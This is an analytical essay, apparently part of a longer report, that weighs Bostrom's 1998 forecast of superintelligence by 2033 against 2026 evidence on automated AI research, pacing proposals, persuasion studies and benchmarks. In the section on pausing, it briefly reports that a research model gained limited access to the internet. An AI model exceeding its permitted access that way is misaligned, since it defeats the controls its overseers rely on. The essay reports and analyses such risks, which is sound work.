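People who expect a rapid acceleration mostly extend current trends. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Lockwood quotes Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writing that AI might autonomously build its next generation within one to two years, and Futunn quotes another co-founder, Jack Clark, giving a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*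 that METR's evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted their detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks such projections confuse several different things. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet those companies still need people, and the benefits for users remain unclear. He expects research to go the same way. People can hand a task to a machine once they understand it well enough to specify it, but they will still have to do the work between tasks that nobody can specify. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures.

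The software precedent is a good reason to distrust a graph of automated tasks, but a weaker reason to distrust METR's result, which measures the resulting models rather than the code that went into them. The work between tasks may also shrink, since Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. In January, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. The evidence since then shows that the loop already has a sizeable effect, but it doesn't show that each turn will be faster than the last.

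Money strengthens the loop. Bostrom predicted that funding would increase once AI reached human level, because each further improvement would then be worth much more, but the increase began earlier. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Much of that money pays for chips. AI can also get more work out of existing chips. Willison reports that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of serving its users by 20%, so the same budget can serve 25% more. Revenue can't grow eightfold a year for many more years, however, because it would soon exceed the size of the world economy.

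### Copying a trained mind

Bostrom argued that once one AI excelled in a field, later ones could load its program or table of weights and immediately perform equally well, without repeating the training. He was right about exact copies. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a data centre can copy in minutes.

The copies still need hardware, but the computer used for training can run many of them. A computer powerful enough to train GPT-3 in a month could afterwards run some 30,000 copies of it, each producing ten tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The first human-level AI in Bostrom's forecast would therefore probably be copied soon after it was trained. This may matter more than faster chips, because a laboratory could put thousands of copies to work as researchers on the day training finished.

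Moving a single skill between different machines is harder. Two networks trained separately store what they have learned in different places, so nobody can simply copy the chess skill from one into the other. Averaging the weights of two networks sometimes combines their skills, but usually only if both began as copies of the same trained model. Bostrom allowed for this, saying that merging the best parts of several AIs would depend on how modular they were.

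Developers now get round this problem with a method he did not mention, distillation, in which they train one model, the "student", on the output of another, the "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, using about 800,000 examples. A much smaller student then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the student's size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved only 47%. Distillation therefore passes on most of a skill and costs much less than developing it. However, the student still has to be trained, and it usually performs somewhat worse than the teacher.

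Bostrom also called the achievements of artificial intellects "additive" in a way that human achievements are not. That is doubtful for copies of the same model, because they share its blind spots. Narayanan worries that research will become more uniform as everyone relies on the same few models. A thousand copies can try experiments in parallel, but they may think of fewer different ones than a thousand people would.

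It is also unclear whether many copies of a human-level AI would together count as a superintelligence. A million copies sending each other messages would look rather like a company, which Bostrom's definition excludes. If they shared what they learned quickly enough to answer as one mind, they would be closer to what he meant.

### Would people choose to stop?

Bostrom thought profit would "easily overpower" any resistance to developing AI up to human level. He could imagine strong political opposition to going further, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to human survival, but he doubted that they could agree on a ban and enforce it.

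The opposition Bostrom expected has appeared somewhat early. He pictured "technophobes" calling for a halt, but in July 2026 employees of the leading AI laboratories called for restraint. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures. Notebookcheck lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signers, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

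The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the signers' reasoning that no company or country can do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by carrying on whatever its rivals do. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said openly that it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Bostrom described this pressure, which affects even people who share the fear.

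Yet governments and companies did hold back some AI models in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages. OpenAI also held back voluntarily. In August it announced a two-week pause of some training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in safety tests.

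These interruptions lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model from the public also does little to slow the feedback loop, because the company can still use it for research. Axios reported in November that both OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

Amodei's proposals are meant to slow that internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI's growing part in building AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggested a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. But he called a general pause "both infeasible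 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem to object, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

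The rule would delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the reasoning is sound. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

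Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. But he would resume development, as slowly as possible, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Bostrom's prediction that no ban would succeed has held so far, although negotiations have barely begun.

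Bostrom's claim that the path has no natural stopping point looks weaker than it did in 1998. Narayanan thinks that a closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, is a better target for regulation than limits on computing power, because that is where people could lose control. But a laboratory could approach a closed loop gradually, automating a few per cent of its research at a time. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this problem because it starts when a model finishes training, a date that an inspector can check. Somebody would still have to decide which models are advanced enough for the rule to apply.

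## How did Bostrom revise his forecast?

Bostrom became more cautious about his forecast date between 1998 and 2014, then much less cautious once AI began to improve quickly. The changes are hard to measure because he seldom gave a probability and sometimes forecast human-level AI instead of superintelligence.

### From the draft to the published paper

When Bostrom revised the paper in October 1998, he changed much of the wording but none of the dates. He still counted from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 and still expected the brain science by 2012, although fifteen years from the revision would have been 2013.

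Most of the edits weakened a claim. In the 1997 draft, Bostrom predicted that once human-level AI existed, "it will not be very long before there is superintelligence". In the revision, he predicted only that superintelligence would soon be "technologically feasible", which leaves open whether anyone builds it. He also wrote in the draft that the knowledge needed to simulate large groups of neurons efficiently "might well" be available by 2004 to 2008, and changed "might well" to "might" in the revision.

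He also cut a passage on nanotechnology from the conclusion. In the draft he had written that nanotechnology "would quickly give superior intelligence" and most likely superintelligence as well. Nothing else in the draft supported this, and a footnote mentioned nanotechnology only as a longer-term consideration. The cut barely weakened his argument, since he had set out to show that superintelligence might come soon even without nanotechnology.

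A few edits made the paper sound more confident. Bostrom had written that commercial and military pressure would "overpower" any resistance to human-level AI, and he changed this to "easily overpower". He dropped a warning that "we cannot even be 100% sure" that the brain's requirement lies between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, though he added "probably" to the range itself. In the opening line, "attempts to outline the case" became "outlines the case". Overall the revision is more careful than the draft, but Bostrom kept the 2033 date.

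In August 1998, between the two versions of the paper, Bostrom posted his *FAQ* to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists. The only date he gave there was later than the paper's. He wrote that many transhumanists, "but by no means all", expected superintelligence in the first half of the next century, or by 2050. He also wrote that computers would match the brain if Moore's law held for "a few decades", whereas in his paper he wrote that they might do so as early as 2004. The *FAQ* is poor evidence that he had changed his mind, because he was reporting the views of a movement and he repeated "the first third of the next century" in the revised paper less than three months later.

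### Ten years of postscripts

In the first three postscripts, Bostrom reported progress but did not change his dates. In October 1998, he welcomed a new way of stacking chips, as well as the supercomputer that IBM had promised. Stacking allowed more connections between chips, and a shortage of connections had limited neural networks built in hardware. In August 2000, he asked, "Is progress still on schedule?" and answered that hardware was ahead of schedule and that software progress was "more difficult to quantify".

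By October 2005, just over half of the fifteen years Bostrom had allowed for brain science had passed. He wrote that neuroscience was advancing "at a rapid clip" but did not say whether 2012 still looked right. He saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI and thought much of the paper could now be rewritten.

Bostrom also discussed nanotechnology again in 2005, this time as a way to copy a particular person's brain into a computer. He added that people might then improve the copy's design until it was better than a human mind as well as faster. He gave no date for any of this.

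The fourth postscript, from March 2008, is the only one about the forecast itself. Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that someone could also make the opposing case. All things considered, he would assign "less than a 50% probability to superintelligence being developed by 2033". He still thought people should take the possibility seriously. He had noticed somewhat more interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like a person's, but again no major breakthrough.

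### Clarification or retreat?

The original wording supports Bostrom. The abstract presents "the case for believing that we will have superhuman artificial intelligence", and the 1997 draft opens with nearly the same words, so he did not invent the distinction in 2008. In the conclusion he called it "likely" that the hardware would exist in the first quarter of the century, but only "not implausible" that brain science would be ready within fifteen years.

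A person can also find every step of an argument likely and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose the hardware has an 80% chance of being ready in time and, if it is, the software has a 60% chance of being ready too. Suppose there is then a 90% chance that human-level AI soon makes superintelligence possible, and a 90% chance that people choose to build it. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 39%.

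Even so, if Bostrom already thought in 1998 that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not, readers of the paper could hardly have guessed it. He discussed some objections but outlined no opposing case. He closed by predicting that superior artificial intellects "will probably be created nevertheless", even without a guarantee of safety. In 2000 he treated his own dates as a schedule when he asked whether progress was keeping to it.

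There is also some evidence that he changed his mind. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he had put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years, or by about 2037, at more than 50%. That is consistent with less than 50% by 2033 only if he would have given even odds for some date between 2033 and 2037. He may have held that view for eleven years, but the range is narrow, and it seems more likely that he had grown less optimistic after a decade in which computers sped up as expected and he saw no breakthrough in general AI.

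The postscript fairly describes what Bostrom wrote in 1998, but he had probably become less confident in the forecast since then. Nobody can tell how much less confident, because "less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%.

### Fifty years instead of thirty-five

While he was still adding postscripts, Bostrom made the argument again for a wider audience in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He dated the essay 2000, but recalled in his reply to critics that he had written it in 1999. *Futures* published it in 2003. This time he aimed to show that human-level AI "might well appear within the next half century", or by about 2050.

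Bostrom kept his range for the brain, 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, but replaced his two earlier doubling times with a longer one of two years. Despite the longer doubling time, he still expected supercomputers to reach the upper figure before 2019, in the middle of his earlier range of 2015 to 2024.

The explanation is that Bostrom started from the 10^15 operations per second that IBM was planning for about 2005, instead of the 1.5 × 10^12 of December 1997. Getting from 10^15 to 10^17 is a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, which takes 13 years and leads to 2018. Starting from the 1997 machine, the same slow rate would have led to the end of 2029. Supercomputers did pass 10^17 in 2018, but Bostrom was partly lucky, because IBM's machine was slower than planned and later growth was faster than he assumed.

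Bostrom added only "a few years" for AI researchers to get such machines, instead of up to ten as before. On these figures, they would have the machines in the early 2020s, leaving more than 25 years to solve the software problem before 2050. In the slowest case in his paper, they would not get the machines until 2034, too late to solve it by 2033. The fifty-year forecast is therefore much more robust than the one for 2033, even though their hardware estimates are almost the same.

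Bostrom's claim is also more modest, and mainly concerns where the burden of proof lies. He wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, so anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption". In his reply to critics, he put the claim slightly differently, saying that "substantial probability should be assigned" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years.

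"Substantial" could mean 20% or 70%, so the essay doesn't show whether his expected date had changed since 1997. He didn't need a more precise figure to support his practical conclusion that people should give the prospect serious attention, because even a 20% chance of something so important would be reason enough.

### What the experts expected

One of those critics, Ellen Jenkins, had pointed out that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous, conscious AI was possible. Bostrom replied that many others believed in it. Neither had figures, but Bostrom collected some about ten years later.

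Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at two conferences on AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. Across all groups, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Respondents typically gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty.

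These answers fit Bostrom's 2008 postscript. A straight line between the first two dates gives about a one-in-three chance of human-level AI by 2033, and the chance of superintelligence by then would have to be lower. But only 170 of the 549 people he and Müller approached answered, and those who find the subject exciting may have been more willing to reply.

Bostrom reported the survey in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but he thought the respondents were too confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2075 and would have given more weight to much later dates. He thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and might come considerably sooner or much later. He gave no date for superintelligence, saying only that it might follow fairly soon.

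He was also wary of the field's record. He noted in the book that since the 1940s people had kept predicting that human-level AI was about twenty years away. He called this a "sweet spot" for forecasters because it is close enough to interest people but far enough off for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. Twenty years is also about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers, which limits the embarrassment if they are wrong. His own 1998 forecast was for 35 years ahead, in the year he would turn 60, so he has a fair chance of living to see whether it was right.

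Another survey appeared to contradict him. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. According to BioEdge (2025), 92% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never happen. About 25% thought it would never happen. One respondent's estimate was "Centuries most likely. But not never."

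The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom and Müller asked for probabilities, mainly about human-level AI, while Etzioni asked for a single answer about superintelligence. Someone who gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 and expected superintelligence to take several more years would have told Etzioni that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni's result does show that very few of his respondents in 2016 would have chosen a date as early as 2033.

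### Shorter again from 2025

By 2025 Bostrom sounded quite different, saying in an interview that he could not be confident that superintelligence was more than a year or two away. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him telling *The London Standard*, about progress in AI, "It's all happening now." He was impressed by how fast AI had advanced over the past several years, and thought the world was "on the track towards" AGI.

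That last remark is weaker than it sounds. Even a 10% chance over the next two years would stop a careful person from being confident that it won't happen, and the remark doesn't imply a most likely date. But it is very different from his view in 2014, when he wanted to give more weight to dates after 2075.

In July 2026 Bostrom discussed superintelligence with the podcaster Joe Rogan. Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of the conversation, reports that both thought it could emerge within a few years rather than decades. Bostrom said the computing power available for AI was growing by about 240% a year. That is a 3.4-fold annual increase, while the faster of the two rates he used in 1998 was a doubling. The summary is not in his own words, and "could" is again weaker than a prediction. Still, a few years from 2026 would end before 2033, so he now takes seriously an arrival before the date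 to which he had given less than even odds.

### From when it will come to when it should

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) addresses a different question: when would it be best to launch a superintelligence, given that it might kill everyone? He compares the decision to heart surgery that could be fatal for a patient who will die before long without it.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose low risk of death, if it never rose, would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

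(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In a simplified calculation, a person with 40 years left on average has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Suppose the launch carries a 50% risk today, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 45%, so the chance of a successful launch has risen from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. That far outweighs a 2.5% chance of dying first. As the risk falls, each further year brings a smaller gain. At a risk of 20%, another year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which only just offsets the chance of dying. On these numbers,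 the best time to launch is after almost nine years.

In Bostrom's own tables, most of the best delays are likewise under ten years. The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Longer delays make sense if people care less about the distant future, since centuries of extra life then count for less. For many of the cases he tried, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use.

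All this counts only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but notes his 2003 argument that very long delays could be best for them if waiting made extinction less likely. Shortform reports that he thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but that economic and competitive pressure probably rules out a voluntary one. He had expected much the same in 1998.

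| Year | Text | Event | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *Predictions from Philosophy?* | Superintelligence | Within 40 years | More than 50% |
| 1997 | Draft of the paper | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | "The case for"; no probability |
| 1998 | *FAQ* | Superintelligence | By 2050 | The view of "many" transhumanists |
| 1998 | Revised paper | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | "The case for"; no probability |
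| 2000 | *When Machines Outsmart Humans* | Human-level AI | Within 50 years | "Might well appear" |
| 2003 | Reply to critics | Machines outsmart humans | Within 50 years | "Substantial probability" |
| 2008 | Fourth postscript | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Less than 50% |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Human-level AI | By mid-century | A fairly sizeable chance |
| 2025 | Interview | Superintelligence | Within a year or two | Not confident that it won't happen |
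| 2026 | Rogan interview, as Shortform summarises it | Superintelligence | Within a few years | Possible |

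## How likely does superintelligence by 2033 look in December 2026?

Superintelligence by 2033 looks much more likely now than it did in 2008, when Bostrom gave it less than even odds, but it is probably still less likely than not. By his definition, a superintelligence must be much smarter than the best human brains. The best AI systems of late 2026 beat the best people at some of the things the definition names, but fail at others that most people find easy.

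### Scientific creativity

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

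Claude contributed ideas as well as details. According to Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and then "Claude far outpaced me". He gives the example of an argument that Stepanov had used on an easier version of the problem. The argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

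AI has also been productive across an unusually wide range of mathematics. OpenAI released more than 700 papers in October. According to the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, quoted in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), they included claimed solutions to every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career. Calegari, a number theorist, found "tremendous ideas" in the papers but also terrible writing and some errors. He adds that they made very little progress on the main problems of the Langlands program, a set of deep conjectures that connect number theory to other fields.

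Many mathematicians object to treating such results as the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published by Tao (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems but call this only a "proxy" for understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't skip the understanding and just ask for the answers, because without it they don't know which answers they need. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept some human proofs that run to thousands of pages and that no one person can fully absorb.

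Much of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, which doesn't affect whether AI meets Bostrom's definition. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the Riemann proof unreadable to humans, but an intellect far above ours might well produce proofs we can't read. The objection matters more when it concerns who chooses the questions. Calegari says that solving every problem in the Langlands program wouldn't finish number theory, just as the periodic table didn't finish chemistry, because it would open new areas to explore. So far people have mostly chosen which areas to explore. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), they still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results.

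The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a test that covers this. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. To pass, the AI would have to identify what was wrong with the existing theory of gravity and find a better one. Until an AI does something comparable, the fairest conclusion is that AI can outdo the best mathematicians at solving many problems that people have already stated, but that its creativity in the rest of science is much less certain.

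### Social skills

The best evidence on social skills comes from experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had nearly 7,000 people hold typed conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved people's agreement with a policy 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

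The AI did even better at raising money. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, people who talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and people who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The two sides were equally persuasive once the researchers held the AI to human length and speed and gave the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool for practising against it. These results look like what Bostrom called weak superintelligence, roughly human ability at a much higher speed. Still, a draw with well-prepared champions is impressive, and the models in the study were older than the best ones of late 2026.

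The effects on opinion mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect. People were poor at telling which claims were true, and false claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. Winning a short argument with a stranger is therefore quite different from earning a colleague's trust over several years or calming a frightened patient. The study shows that AI can beat the best people at one social skill in one medium. Other social skills remain to be tested.

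### General wisdom

Bostrom didn't explain how to recognise general wisdom, and there is no accepted test for it. A high score on a written exam about moral or practical dilemmas would be weak evidence of wisdom, because a language model is trained on a great deal of wise advice and can imitate it without having good judgement.

Looking at the consequences of advice would be better. Researchers could randomly assign people who face a hard decision, such as whether to change careers or have a risky operation, to get advice from either an AI or the most respected human advisers. Years later, they could compare how the two groups had fared and how many people in each regretted following the advice. Governments could run a similar comparison on policy proposals. Forecasting is easier to score and tests one part of wisdom, knowing how much confidence the evidence justifies.

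Mowshowitz gives an example of AI failing at this. Asked about the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day period, Claude answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". It later acknowledged that its biggest mistake was not considering why someone would ask, which might have led a shrewd person to suspect that there was news. But one anecdote is weak evidence, and human forecasters also did badly on this problem.

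It takes years to collect good evidence on whether advice was sound. If a candidate for superintelligence appears in 2032, nobody will know by the end of 2033 how its advice on careers or policy turned out, so whether it meets this part of the definition may still be undecided then.

### Practically every field

AI still gets some easy questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that require no expertise, in groups of four similar versions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 18 models, got 97.8% of the questions right on a single try.

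That is higher than the 90.8% average for people who tried the original version of each question. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had answered correctly, which raises the human score, and that some earlier model had got wrong, which probably lowers the models' scores.

They also used a stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on 97.8% of individual tries, so if its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its score of 92.4% means that its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, so asking again won't fix them.

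About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. People found the visual questions easiest and had more trouble with logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Another November benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

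These weaknesses may not last until 2033. Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, had a strict score of 49.7%, so one update removed almost half of the failures. For now, a model that miscounts coffee mugs does not meet Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than people in practically every field, even if "practically" allows for a few exceptions. Epoch AI's finding that none of the leading models met its standard for an employee supports this conclusion.

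Physical work is harder to judge. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect, so it doesn't need a body. But surgery and plumbing are fields too, and doing them well takes a good deal of intelligence, so on a reasonable reading a superintelligence should be able to control a suitable robot at least as skilfully as the best surgeon controls a scalpel. None of the evidence above is about this kind of skill, and developers have no record of it comparable in size to the text that language models learn from.

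### What forecasters expect

Forecasters seldom give a date for superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Most predict AGI, which can mean anything from a system with typical human abilities to one that beats most experts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, describes three from 2026. The table adds forecasts by Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and AI researchers.

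| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI that can do an AI laboratory's coding in place of people | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
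| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Digg reported his estimate and described it as provisional. Hassabis had previously expected AGI in three to five years, according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026). The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes, doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether its prediction came true. The report does grade its own past predictions, and it rates two of the ten it made in 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

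Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a much higher standard than Legg's. But Hassabis also sets a high standard, that a machine must match Einstein, and he expects it to be met about twenty years sooner than the panel expects for its own.

The survey of researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues is three years old and shows how unstable such answers are. The same participants gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The combined forecast also gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a straight line from there to 50% in 2047 puts the chance by 2033 at about 22%.

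Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to AGI stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035.

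Forecasters also misjudged when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in the 2040s as of July, and just before the announcement they still expected it around 2035. Afterwards, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks they overreacted. If forecasters can miss by nine years on a question with a clear answer, their dates for something as vague as AGI deserve little trust, whether early or late.

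### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The main reason for doubt is that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky, who fears rapid progress, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". That includes much of mathematics and programming, but not obviously wisdom, leadership or deciding which scientific question is worth ten years' work, because nobody can give a machine millions of quick, reliable scores for those.

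Reliability may also come slowly. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, just after Bostrom's date. He had concluded from his time at Tesla that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Even a system that gets each step right 97.8% of the time will finish a 100-step task correctly only about one time in nine if it never notices its mistakes. Karpathy also pointed out that models don't keep learning from their work as an employee does.

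In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of the researchers who responded thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Even if they are right, AGI may not be far away, because developers keep changing their methods. The reasoning models that began to appear in 2024, for example, did more than scale up the old approach.

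Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that in some fields trained people already perform close to the best possible level, so no machine could do much better. For example, chance limits how well anyone can predict an election. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion study is some evidence against the second prediction, but giving away a few pence hardly goes against anyone's interests. If they are right about many fields, it may be impossible for any AI to meet Bostrom's definition as written.

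### Putting a number on 2033

As a rough calculation, suppose human-level AI must arrive by the end of 2030 to leave three years for the step to superintelligence. Someone who trusts the company leaders might give that a 70% chance, and a 60% chance that superintelligence follows in time, for a combined 42%. Someone closer to the LEAP panel might say 15% and 50%, for a combined 7.5%. If the faster view gets twice as much weight because of its better recent record, the average is about 30%.

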